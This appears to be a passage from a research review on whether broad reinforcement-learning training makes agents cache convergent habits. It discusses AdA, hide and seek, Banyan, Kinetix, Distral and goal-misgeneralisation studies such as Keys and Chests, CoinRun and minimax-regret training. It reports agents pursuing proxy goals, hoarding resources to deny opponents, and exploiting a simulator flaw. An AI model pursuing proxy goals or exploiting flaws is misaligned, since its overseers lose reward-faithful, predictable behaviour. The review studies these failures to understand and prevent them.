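- **Number of attempts.** Agents that trained on up to six trials stopped improving after about 13. Agents that trained on up to 24 trials, with a longer memory, kept improving in episodes that lasted over 30 minutes. A longer memory didn't help without the extra trials in training.

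The last two results are some evidence against the idea that broad training alone produces a general habit of trying things out. An agent trained on millions of tasks didn't learn to adapt if its memory was unsuitable, and how long it kept learning depended on how many attempts it was used to getting at each task.

The original XLand agents experimented on objects but not on other players. A separate version of AdA, which trained half the time on two-player tasks with a shared goal, did better. On 216 test tasks that one player could solve alone, two copies of AdA scored much higher than one copy with a partner that acted at random. In the probe tasks, the copies explored solutions, sometimes separately and sometimes together, then divided the work. The agents learned to coordinate when training rewarded it, though coordinating with a player who shares the same goal is easier than leading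 one whose goal is unknown.

### Hide and seek

In OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a single game, hide and seek, played by two teams of one to three agents in a simulated arena. Hiders receive a reward of 1 on each step when all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them. Seekers receive the opposite. The arena contains walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps, and the agents can move objects or lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers can't move and no one receives a reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

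The reward doesn't mention boxes or ramps. As the two teams trained against each other, they went through six strategies:

| Team | Strategy | Appeared after about |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Seekers chase, hiders run away | the start |
| Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock it | 25 million games |
| Seekers | Use a ramp to climb into the shelter | 100 million games |
| Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | 110 million games |
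| Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | 380 million games |
| Hiders | Lock every spare box before building the shelter | later still |

Agents can ride boxes because of a flaw in the simulation. An agent can push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, and if it grabs the box beneath it, the box moves too. Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last strategy to emerge.

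Locking every spare box looks a lot like acquiring resources. The hiders have no use for these boxes themselves, but lock them to keep the seekers from using them. The teams' rewards are exactly opposed, unlike in Harris and Suo's mazes, so taking away the seekers' options helps the hiders as much as gaining options themselves.

Variants of the game show that control of the boxes helps with more than one goal. When hiders could also earn reward by eating food while hidden, they built their shelter around the food. In another variant, hiding earned no reward. Seekers scored by collecting food, and hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. The hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with boxes, although Baker and colleagues had expected them to build a large fort around the food.

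Moving and securing boxes is therefore a convergent means in this world, at least for the few goals the researchers tried. But they trained separate agents for each variant, so this result, like the theorems on power, doesn't show that one agent trained on many goals would store the habit.

Locking could still easily be a habit. Hiders do much of their locking when nobody can earn reward, so locking a harmless ramp doesn't reduce their reward if they still have time to build a shelter. To test this, the researchers could freeze the hiders' weights and have them play against seekers that can never move, or in an arena where the ramps are too low to be useful. If the hiders still dragged ramps to the edge, they would be following a cached behaviour or a wrong prediction about the seekers. Baker and colleagues don't report such a test.

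### Competition or variety?

Hide and seek suggests that competition can produce complex behaviour without many goals. When one team finds a better strategy, it changes the problem that the other team has to solve. For example, hiders have no reason to lock ramps until the seekers learn to use them. The order in which the strategies appeared supports this explanation.

Baker and colleagues compared competition with curiosity, which rewards agents for reaching situations they have rarely been in. Curious agents moved boxes a lot when only the boxes' positions counted towards how new a situation was, but much less when everything the agents could observe counted. The researchers had to choose which aspects of the world counted as interesting for the curious agents, while the competing agents learned to use boxes without such help.

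Variety also mattered in hide and seek, in this case variety in the arena. Baker and colleagues reduced it step by step and recorded how many of the six strategies appeared.

| Team size | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, shapes vary | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, shapes vary | random | none | 4 |
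| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | fixed | none | 2 |

Fixing the team size and the boxes made no difference while the walls were random. Removing the walls made a large difference, but agents also use walls as parts of shelters, so removing them changes what agents can build as well as how much the arena varies. A simpler arena gives clearer evidence. It had one room with fixed walls, two boxes, one ramp, and doors whose positions changed, and the agents still reached the fourth strategy. They couldn't lock ramps in this version, so the hiders pulled the ramp into the room and blocked the doors. Agents can evidently learn to keep a useful object from their opponents in a game with very little variety.

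AdA, however, experimented because the rules were hidden and it could use what it learned. Competition can't explain this, because the main version trained alone. The hiders locked up ramps because seekers would otherwise use them. Both behaviours arose because they helped the agents earn reward in training, and neither needed a wide range of goals. The range of goals may still determine how well a behaviour carries over to new tasks.

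### How well the hide-and-seek skills transferred

Baker and colleagues checked this with five new tasks that used the same kinds of objects and controls. They trained the hide-and-seek agents further on each task and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents first trained with a curiosity reward.

| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Find a box, lock it and return to the start | slightly better than both |
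| Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | slightly better than both |
| Remember how many boxes went behind each wall | slightly worse than the curious agents |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | same final score as starting from scratch, but slower to reach it |

The hide-and-seek agents had built shelters in hundreds of millions of games, but this gave them no advantage when they had to build one for a different purpose. On the two building tasks, agents from the first stage of training, before any tool use, did about as well as later ones. Baker and colleagues suspect that where the hide-and-seek agents did better, they were reusing what they had learned about perceiving the world, not their skills.

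The agents coped better with small changes to their own game. The hiders' reward fell only gradually with four to six hiders, or with three or four ramps. Training always used two ramps, so the ramp result is a mild exception to Shah's rule of thumb that agents cope only with features that varied in training. The network's design probably helped, because it processes every ramp with the same weights and can take in any number of them.

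XLand's agents gained far more from their earlier training than the hide-and-seek agents did when they practised new, hand-made tasks. This fits the idea that training on a wide range of tasks makes skills easier to reuse, and Baker and colleagues also expected more diverse environments to have this effect. But the two projects used different worlds, networks, tests and amounts of training, and any of these differences could explain some of the gap.

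## Experiments that vary the breadth of training

The XLand ablations did not vary the number of tasks, and both pools of tasks in the AdA experiment came from the same generator. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces Banyan, a world in which researchers can increase one kind of variety and hold everything else fixed.

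### Recipes on a small grid

A Banyan task takes place on a six-by-six grid with a few walls. The agent has to make a goal object by following a recipe that it can't see. The recipe is a tree. Its leaves are the objects on the grid at the start, its root is the goal object, and the agent makes everything in between by transforming one object or putting two next to each other. In the simplest tasks, the goal object is already on the grid and the agent only has to pick it up. In the most complex, the longest path through the recipe contains six objects.

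The agent sees the whole grid and the goal, and it carries one object at a time. A given pair of objects combines in the same way in every task, so the agent can learn the result once and reuse it. Some pairs are traps, and if the agent puts one of the objects down beside the other, they merge and the episode ends with a reward of −1.

Seth and colleagues can vary three parts of a task separately:

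- the layout, meaning where the walls are and where the objects lie
- the identities of the objects that fill the recipe
- the shape of the recipe, meaning how many steps it has and which steps depend on which

They trained agents on one set of tasks and then, without resetting anything, on a second set of new ones. They repeated this with more or less variety in the first set and compared the runs by their transfer gap:

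Δᵢ = S_start(dᵢ) − S_end(dᵢ₋₁)

Here dᵢ is the i-th set of tasks, S_start is the agent's success rate at the start of a set, and S_end is its success rate at the end. An agent that finishes the first set at 90% and begins the second at 40% has a gap of −0.5. An agent that learned nothing would have a gap of zero, so the gap means little without the success rates. In Banyan, the agents with more varied training also began the second set with a higher success rate, so their small gaps reflect skill.

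| What varies | Transfer gap as variety grows | Effect of variety on old tasks after training on new ones | Can the agent reuse an order of steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layouts | moves towards zero | none visible | yes |
| Object identities | moves towards zero | none visible | yes |
| Recipe shapes | moves towards zero | marked improvement | no, each shape needs its own |

Seth and colleagues explain the difference between the rows by what recurs from task to task. If two tasks have the same recipe shape, the agent can go through the steps in the same order, even if the walls and the objects to combine differ. A new shape requires a new order, so an agent that has to handle many shapes learns more about how recipes work in general. That would explain why practice on new shapes also helped with old ones.

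The results were the same for two learning algorithms, one that learns a policy directly and one that learns the value of each action and picks the best. With the second algorithm, agents with more varied training also made smaller errors in predicting reward when they first encountered the new tasks.

In another test, the agent steers a point around a square arena and brings objects to a station that combines them. The gap was about −0.95, close to the worst possible, when the first set had a single recipe, and about −0.5 when it had 1,000. Even with 1,000 recipes, the success rate still dropped by about 50 percentage points when the recipes changed. Training on more recipes also helped the agent retain old skills. After training on the second set, the agent lost about 0.8 of its success rate on the first set when that set had one recipe, and almost none when it had 1,000.

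This is the best evidence so far that breadth by itself makes skills carry over to new tasks. It is little evidence about convergent means, because an order of steps is useful for recipes of one shape and not for most goals. It is also little evidence about caching, because one can't tell from success rates whether an agent recalls the order or works it out.

Banyan, as published, also could not reveal a useless habit of collecting things. The grid starts with only the objects that the recipe needs, so an agent that picks up everything it sees never picks up an unneeded object. The agent also gets a reward of 0.1 the first time it picks up each object in the recipe, so picking up ten such objects would earn as much as finishing the task. If Banyan agents collected objects for no reason, this bonus would be the first explanation to check. The arena with the point does contain objects that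 the recipe doesn't need, so counting how often agents fetch them would be easy, but Seth and colleagues report only success and transfer there.

### Ten sets of tasks in a row

The benefit of breadth changed when Seth and colleagues extended training to ten sets of tasks, one after another. Each set combined n layouts with n recipe shapes, and n ranged from 1 to 256.

With n = 16, agents kept improving, from solving about 69% of tasks at the end of the first set to about 94% at the end of the tenth. With n = 256, their success rate barely fell at each change of tasks, but it also improved little, from about 79% at the end of the third set to 81% at the end of the tenth. Their success rate on the first set rose from about 77% to 93% while they practised other tasks.

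Seth and colleagues conclude that "what stalls is not learning, but specialization". The agents kept getting better at whatever all the tasks had in common, but they stopped learning the details of each new set. This pattern would appear if the agents relied on general habits. However, they also had less practice on each task, because the amount of training per set stayed the same while the number of tasks grew, and that alone would produce the same pattern.

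The researchers tried larger networks, a different kind of memory, extra training on earlier tasks and a method that keeps replacing the least useful parts of the network, but the plateau remained in every case. When they gave each set of tasks its own copy of the network's final layer, which selects the actions, success fell to about 10% at each change of tasks and the improvement on old tasks disappeared. The behaviour that the tasks shared therefore seems to depend on a shared final layer, so that layer may be a good place to look for habits.

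### More tasks or more data?

Training on more tasks often also means training on more data. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the two. They trained teams of agents only on recorded play and tested them on tasks with different numbers of agents, maps or opponents.

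Training on several tasks instead of one multiplied the average score on new tasks by 5.4 in a warehouse game, 3.2 in a combat game, 2.9 in a game about connecting points on a grid and 1.3 in a foraging game. When Hidaoui and colleagues added more recordings of the same tasks in the warehouse game, scores on those tasks rose, but scores on new tasks levelled off. The number of tasks mattered more than the amount of data, although the comparison covers at most ten training tasks. Agents in the warehouse game also got worse at their training tasks as the number of tasks grew, which the researchers attribute to networks that were too small.

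### A million rule sets and a trillion steps

*XLand-MiniGrid* provides four collections of a million rule sets each. In the simplest collection, the agent only has to meet a hidden goal. In the most complex, tasks can have up to 18 hidden rules, including dead-end rules like those in AdA's tasks. Each collection also contains tasks from the simpler ones, so variety and difficulty increase together, and comparing collections can't isolate the effect of breadth.

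The developers trained agents over repeated attempts at each task, as with AdA. On 4,096 test tasks with 25 attempts each, the agents performed far below the best possible level, especially on the hardest fifth of tasks. This was still true after a trillion training steps on the most varied collection, 40 times as many steps as in the AdA experiment on task pools. Even a huge number of tasks and a huge amount of practice did not produce a good general experimenter.

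The agents had the kind of simple recurrent memory with which AdA also failed to adapt, so the result doesn't show that breadth is useless. Memory alone is a less likely explanation for the results of another test, in which agents did much worse on types of goal that the developers had left out of training, even in the simplest collection. This fits Shah's rule of thumb, since a million rule sets can still leave out a kind of variation that a test requires.

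### Physics puzzles

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-dimensional physics simulation in which a program assembles random machines out of shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one, but the agent may control a car, a walking body, a catapult or a random heap of parts.

Most random levels are trivial or impossible. Training therefore concentrates on levels where p(1 − p) is high, where p is the agent's success rate on the level. This score peaks at 0.25 for levels the agent solves half the time and is 0 for levels it always or never solves. After 5 billion steps, the agent could solve most of the small hand-designed levels and some of the medium ones without any practice on them. It made slow, uneven progress on the large ones.

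One experiment tested whether an agent could move whatever body it controlled, a skill that is useful in almost every Kinetix level. The target was out of reach at the top of the screen, so the best the agent could do was move its body underneath. It did this well with a car and with a body driven by thrusters, but less well with a snake. It also performed better than chance with 2,000 random bodies made of three shapes. The skill is general but not a fixed reflex, since the agent moved towards the target wherever it was.

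In a level called Car-Ramp, the agent has to drive away from the target first to pick up enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level for a billion steps never reached the target. The general agent reached it in about 5% of its first attempts and became reliable after a little further training. Training also rewarded the agent for getting closer to the target, so its failures might come from a habit of heading straight for it, but poor control of the car would explain them equally well. The researchers saw this advantage over training from scratch in only two of 74 hand-made levels, and in one level the general agent learned more slowly than an agent trained from scratch.

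Matthews and colleagues didn't compare different amounts of variety, but Seth and colleagues did, using between 1 and 65,536 random Kinetix levels in each of ten sets. As in Banyan, agents with a moderate number of levels kept improving from set to set, while those with the most levels reached a plateau but got better at the first set. More recent work also uses Kinetix to study learning over a sequence of tasks, but doesn't always test the effect of breadth. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), for example, only presents agents with twenty hand-made levels, one after another.

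### Networks that can't see the goal

Some researchers have deliberately extracted the behaviour that different tasks share. Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017), in *Distral*, train a separate policy for each task plus one shared policy. The shared policy learns to imitate the average of the others, and each task's policy pays a penalty for departing from it. In its simplest form, each task's policy maximises

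Σ γᵗ (rₜ − c · log[π(aₜ) / π₀(aₜ)])

where π is the probability that the task's policy gives to the chosen action, π₀ is the probability that the shared policy gives to it, and c sets the strength of the penalty. An action that the shared policy finds unlikely is expensive, so the agent takes it only if it earns enough extra reward.

Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, hide information, such as the target's position, from the shared policy. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, compare what the shared policy learns when they hide different information. In all these experiments, the shared policy has to find behaviour that works without knowledge of the goal.

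| Experiment | What the shared policy could see | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Teh and colleagues: two rooms joined by a corridor | position, last action, last reward | keep going the same way along the corridor |
| Galashov and colleagues: four-legged body, moving target | its own body | walk |
| Galashov and colleagues: 30 three-dimensional games | nothing | move forward about 70% of the time and tend to turn right |
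| Tirumala and colleagues: four-legged body, a box, two targets | its own body | wander about |
| the same | its body and the box | push the box around |
| the same | its body and the targets | walk towards the targets |

The corridor shows why such habits make sense. Each task has a goal in one of the two rooms. An agent already heading right along the corridor probably has its goal on the right, so carrying on is a good rule even for a policy with no information about the goal. If the goal moved to the other room when the agent was halfway along, the same rule would take it the wrong way.

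The full agents could override their habits. Galashov and colleagues measured how far the four-legged agent departed from the shared policy as it went from target to target. The difference was small while the agent was walking, when it relied mostly on habit, and rose sharply near each target, where it used information about the goal to stop and turn.

Sharing habits sped up learning considerably when rewards were rare and the body was hard to control, but did little when rewards were frequent or the body was simple. Sharing can also help less when the tasks are more varied, because they have less behaviour in common. Distral outperformed the competing methods on eight mazes and on four navigation tasks, but on eight laser-tag games, which differed the most, it did no better than training a separate agent for each.

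These experiments come close to demonstrating caching. A network that isn't given the goal can't compute whether an action serves it, so its behaviour depends only on the situation. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) uses a similar pair of policies to model habit and deliberate control in the brain. Pushing a box around without access to the goal also resembles the behaviour that the strong claim predicts. Tirumala and colleagues point out that a shared policy with this habit would be a poor fit for a new task in which touching the box reduced reward.

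But the researchers built the habit's container themselves and made agents pay for ignoring it. The key example shows how much this penalty can do. Suppose again that 90% of levels require the key and that the detour for it costs 0.04 of discounted reward in the rest. The shared policy can't see the goal, so it starts by taking the key 90% of the time. In a level where the key is useless, the best policy under the penalty has these odds of taking it anyway:

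odds = (0.9 / 0.1) × e^(−0.04/c)

This gives a probability of about 14% with c = 0.01 and about 55% with c = 0.02. The shared policy then imitates these extra pickups, which increases the penalty for skipping the key and produces more pickups. The process settles at about 17% with c = 0.01, but with c = 0.02 it continues until the agent takes every key.

The habit takes over completely when e^(−0.04/c) is larger than the share of levels in which the key is useless. This condition doesn't depend on the number of levels, so training on a hundred levels or a million gives the same result if that share is the same. Breadth matters here only if it changes how often the habit fails or how much reward the agent loses because of it.

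Ordinary training has no such penalty. A network's limited capacity might have a similar effect, since a rule that ignores the goal may be easier to store than one with exceptions, but these experiments don't measure it.

### What a decisive experiment would look like

Most of these studies measure success and transfer, as does newer work such as *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026). It trains agents in XLand-MiniGrid on goals they set themselves, then tests how well they explore, adapt and learn new tasks. Few studies count how often a habit continues after it has stopped being useful. An exception is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which placed a language-model agent in small grid worlds and removed the locked door but left the key. The useless key still influenced the agent systematically. However,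 the study used an existing agent and didn't vary the breadth of its training.

The missing experiment would combine Banyan's control over variety with a test for useless behaviour. XLand-MiniGrid would suit this experiment because it already has keys and locked doors, and researchers can choose to show agents the goal and the rules.

Researchers would train the same network on 16, 256, 4,096, 65,536 or about a million levels. Each set would include the smaller ones and have the same mix of difficulty. In one group of runs, the key would always be useful. In the others, it would be useless in 1% or 10% of levels, similar to how other researchers randomly placed the coin in some of CoinRun's training levels. Agents would earn reward only for reaching the goal.

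Testing five levels of breadth with three shares of useless keys, and repeating each combination ten times, takes 150 runs. At 10 billion steps each, the runs total 1.5 trillion steps, half of what *XLand-MiniGrid* used for three runs of a trillion steps each.

When the number of training steps is fixed, agents practise each level less as the number of levels grows. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) addresses the same problem in networks trained on mathematical tasks without reinforcement learning. It trained a network on 16 tasks for twice as long as a network on eight, so that both had the same amount of practice on each task. It also removed the training tasks most closely related to the test tasks. Both controls would work for reinforcement learning agents, at least when comparing one breadth of training with the next.

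**Tests.** The researchers would then freeze the weights and put the agents in new levels:

- All the doors are open, and the key lies 2, 5 or 10 steps off the route.
- The key is replaced by an object that does nothing in any level, to find out how often agents pick things up out of curiosity or by accident.
- Two keys are available and only one fits, to check that agents can tell a useful key from a useless one.
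- A wall blocks the usual path to a useless key, to tell a reflex from a goal of having keys.

The main measure would be how much more often agents collect the useless key than the meaningless object, and a second would be the number of wasted steps. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* points out that the exact sequence of subgoals can be computed for every XLand-MiniGrid task, so researchers could identify every pickup that the solution doesn't need.

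| Hypothesis | Useless pickups as breadth grows, if the key always helped in training | Useless pickups as breadth grows, if it sometimes didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth itself stores habits | rise | rise |
| Only variety in the key's usefulness matters | stay high | fall |
| Breadth makes no difference | stay the same | stay the same |

The last column matters most, because only the agents in it could have learned to leave a key alone. If agents still collected more useless keys as their training became broader, even when such keys were common enough to learn from, that would be the first direct support for the strong claim.

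## Experiments in which a means becomes an end: keys and chests

Researchers have run a simpler version of the missing experiment, in which they train an agent on a single goal in many layouts where some means always helps, then put it in levels where that means is useless. These experiments don't vary the range of goals, but they show when the agent forms a habit of pursuing the means and what removes that habit.

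### Keys that open nothing

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues built a maze game called Keys and Chests. The agent picks up any key it touches, and the key goes into an inventory in the top right corner of the screen. If the agent reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. Only opening chests earns reward.

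The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys in its inventory display and spent the rest of the episode on that, leaving chests unopened.

In a training maze with 5 keys and 10 chests, an agent that picks up every key opens 5 chests, which is the maximum, and has no keys left over. An agent that picks up only as many keys as it can use does the same. Surplus keys never occur in training, so an agent has no reason to learn when to stop collecting. In a test maze with 10 keys and 5 chests, the first agent collects 5 keys too many.

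Even in the test, the mistake reduces the agent's discounted return fairly little if the agent still opens every chest. The discount factor was 0.999, so a 100-step detour reduces the value of a later reward by only about 10%.

The strong claim about broad training predicts this behaviour, since the agent kept collecting keys after they had stopped being useful. A key is also a means to the reward, unlike the corner of a maze where the cheese happens to lie. The agent had to find its way to each key in a maze it had never seen, so it was not replaying memorised moves.

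But the agent may not have been able to tell that the surplus keys were useless. It had never met one, so it may have wrongly predicted that every key would open a chest. Its failed attempts to reach the inventory keys suggest a similar confusion, because it had probably seldom seen a long row of them in training. The published results give the agent's lower reward and describe what it did, but they don't include the number of surplus keys it collected per level.

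Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to collect keys because this goal is less sparse than opening chests. An untrained agent wandering around will pick up keys more often than it opens chests, because each chest needs a key. If so, any equally frequent sign of coming reward might have become a target, whether or not it was useful. Researchers could test this by adding a coloured tile that does nothing but that the agent always crosses on its way to a chest. If agents went out of their way to step on tiles in the test, frequency would be a better explanation than usefulness.

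### Shields without monsters

Rohin Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind found a similar habit involving shields. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), they trained agents in a small grid world where agents earn 1 for an apple and lose 1 for colliding with a monster. Picking up a shield earns nothing, but when a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear.

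Monsters are almost always around for the first 25 steps, so a shield is useful. After that, a trained agent has often destroyed them all. An agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields when it played for 200 steps, and it ate fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps picked up shields at about the same rate as a random player once the monsters were gone.

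The 25-step agent collected fewer shields than an agent that always preferred them to apples would have, so its learned behaviour was somewhere between "always get shields" and "get shields when there are monsters". Shields are also closer than keys to the convergent means that the theory describes, because protection from monsters would help with almost any goal in that world.

Shah and colleagues also describe an unintended case. Another DeepMind project had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. A partner that knew the order was often present for part of the episode, and the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still followed it. The agent could see that it was losing reward, but it kept following and did much worse than a random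 player.

Following someone who knows the way is useful for many goals because it provides information. Unlike AdA, which tried things out and then used what it found, this agent ignored clear evidence that its partner was a bad source of information. It had never trained with a partner that misled it, so training had never penalised it for following one.

### A coin that moved

Langosco and colleagues study such cases, which they call goal misgeneralisation. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one that earned reward. An agent that just gets stuck has a different problem, because its skills have failed.

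*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives two preconditions for an agent to pursue the wrong goal competently. A proxy goal must go along with reward in training but not in the new situation, and training must be varied enough for the agent's skills to carry over to new levels. Variety is therefore partly responsible for the problem. An agent trained on a single maze would probably memorise a sequence of moves, which would not help it collect keys in another maze.

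A well-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

They then trained new agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 of the usual 100,000, greatly reduced the error, and doing it in more levels reduced it further.

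Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and about 100 million levels, a thousand times as many as before. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level still ran past it when it was elsewhere. Agents trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere.

Adding exceptions during training doesn't always work so well. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game with the cheese near the top right corner instead of exactly in it. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region where the cheese could lie was quite large. This is probably because going to the corner still takes the agent close to the cheese, so the habit adds only a few steps. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that misses the coin loses the whole reward.

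CoinRun also provides evidence about where a habit is stored. The network outputs a policy, which alone chooses the actions, and a value estimate, which is used in training to judge them. The researchers compared the value estimates for 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

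To check whether the agent was trying to reach the end wall, as this behaviour suggests, the researchers made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through and kept going right, although its value estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy had wrongly learned to move right, while the value estimate had wrongly learned that being at the wall is good. The agent was therefore not choosing actions to reach situations that its value estimate rated highly, and inferring its habit from that estimate would have given the wrong answer.

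It can be hard to tell whether an agent is pursuing a wrong goal or acting on reflex, and Langosco and colleagues propose a test. They ask whether a path is better explained by an agent heading for a fixed place or by a simple device that reacts only to what is directly in front of it. They tried this on paths they had generated themselves in a small grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading efficiently to the goal's old location came from an agent with a goal. The probability was 0.07 for a path that went wrong as soon as the starting point changed. The method is too slow for large worlds, so they did not apply it to the agents that collected keys.

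### How rare can the exceptions be?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn this question into two theorems. They sort levels by whether training there can correct an agent that pursues a proxy goal instead of the true one:

- In a **non-distinguishing level**, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Pursuing the proxy there never costs reward.
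- In a **distinguishing level**, some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns less than the best possible reward under the true goal, by more than some amount C.

A CoinRun level can distinguish the goal of getting the coin from the proxy "go to the end" when the coin is halfway along, but not when it is at the end.

The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Rewards are scaled so that the total for each level lies between 0 and 1. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β afterwards. A policy counts as near-optimal if its average reward in training is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, some near-optimal policy pursues the proxy perfectly after training and falls short of the best possible average by more than βC.

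The proof constructs such a policy by having it pursue the proxy in every level. The policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance.

The second theorem is about regret, which is the best possible reward in a level minus the reward the policy gets. In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses the mix of levels where the current policy has the highest regret, and the policy learns to minimise that regret. The theorem guarantees that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum has regret of at most ε on any mix of levels. The minimum is 0 because a perfect policy that can see the whole level has no regret anywhere.

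Two examples show how the standards differ. In the first, a mouse always goes to the corner of a maze, though the cheese is somewhere else in 1% of training levels. In the second, an agent looking for a pyramid always takes a key, though in 10% of levels it doesn't need one and the five-step detour reduces its reward by 0.04.

| Habit | Share of training levels where it costs reward | Loss in each of those levels | Average loss in training |
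|---|---|---|---|
| Going to the corner | 1% | 1 | 0.01 |
| Taking the key | 10% | 0.04 | 0.004 |

With a tolerance of 0.02, ordinary training accepts both habits, while minimax regret training rejects both because it counts only the loss in the worst level. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of levels after training, the mouse with the corner habit will lose 0.9 on average.

With a tolerance of 0.05, minimax regret training rules out the corner habit but allows the key habit. It prevents habits that sometimes lose a lot of reward, such as always going to the hub when a goal's only reward lies behind the door, but not habits that never lose more than a little. The key habit also passes ordinary training, even though it loses reward on a share of levels larger than the tolerance, because that share multiplied by the loss is within the tolerance. The theorem's condition covers the case where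 each loss could be as large as 1.

The first theorem proves only that the bad policy would be acceptable. Whether training finds it depends on which policies are easiest to learn. The second theorem assumes that the adversary can produce distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them, but it does not require anyone to know the proxy in advance.

The guarantee is also weaker if the agent can't see everything. In the earlier example of the red and blue doors, even the best policy has an average regret of 0.5 if the agent can't test the key first. An adversary may keep choosing such games and never choose a level where the agent wastes 0.04 on a useless key. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) points out that once the agent has reached the best achievable regret bound, the adversary samples only levels where regret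 can't fall further.

### Random levels against chosen levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three grid games, including their own version of Keys and Chests. A mouse moves around a 13-by-13 grid with random walls. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. An episode ends after 128 steps or when the mouse has opened as many chests as it can, so collecting surplus keys mainly uses up time. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

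The ordinary method was to draw levels at random from this mix. The researchers compared it with two methods that approximate minimax regret training:

- **Prioritised replay** keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It alternates between drawing new levels at random to estimate the agent's regret on them and training the agent on levels from the store. It keeps the levels with the highest regret.
- **ACCEL** does the same, but also makes small random changes to the levels it has just trained on, such as moving a wall or a key, and keeps the new versions if the agent's regret on them is high. In the main experiments, these changes never altered the number of keys or chests.

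Both methods require the highest possible reward for each level. The researchers either calculated it exactly, which in Keys and Chests meant checking 21,600 possible orders of collection, or estimated it as the highest reward the agent had ever earned in that level.

| Game | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed with random sampling | Share needed with ACCEL and exact regret |
|---|---|---|---|
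| Cheese in the Corner | go to the corner | about 10% | 0.001%, the lowest positive share tested |
| Cheese on a Dish | go to the dish | about 1% | 0.001% |
| Keys and Chests | collect keys | about 10% | 0.001% |

The Keys and Chests result counters part of the objection to the original experiment. Each agent trained for 400 million steps, or at least 3 million episodes. When 1% of episodes had surplus keys, the agent had roughly 30,000 episodes in which to learn that the extra keys were useless. Under random sampling, it still collected too many keys.

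The researchers also checked that the low scores came from collecting keys rather than from general incompetence. The agents did well in ordinary levels, and when they did badly in levels with surplus keys, they carried more keys on average. A mouse in these levels never needs more than three keys.

ACCEL with exact regret removed the habit even when only one random level in 100,000 had surplus keys, because once it had stored such a level, it could copy and vary it to give the agent plenty of practice. When no random levels had surplus keys, there was nothing to copy. Another version, whose random changes could turn ordinary levels into ones with surplus keys, removed the habit even when the original mix had no such levels.

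But ACCEL did worse than random sampling in Keys and Chests when it had to estimate regret. The estimate relies on the agent having done well in the level at least once, because it compares the agent's average reward with the best it has earned there. Suppose the best possible reward in a level is 2.8, and an agent that always gathers keys first averages 2.45 and has never earned more than 2.5. Its real regret is 0.35, but the estimate is 0.05, so the level looks hardly worth practising. The estimate can therefore understate how much reward a habit loses, most likely when the better behaviour is hard to find by accident.

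Choosing the levels with the lowest rewards instead of the highest regret doesn't solve the problem. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse couldn't reach the cheese in about 80% of the levels stored this way, compared with about 18% of ordinary random levels, and the agents then learned almost nothing.

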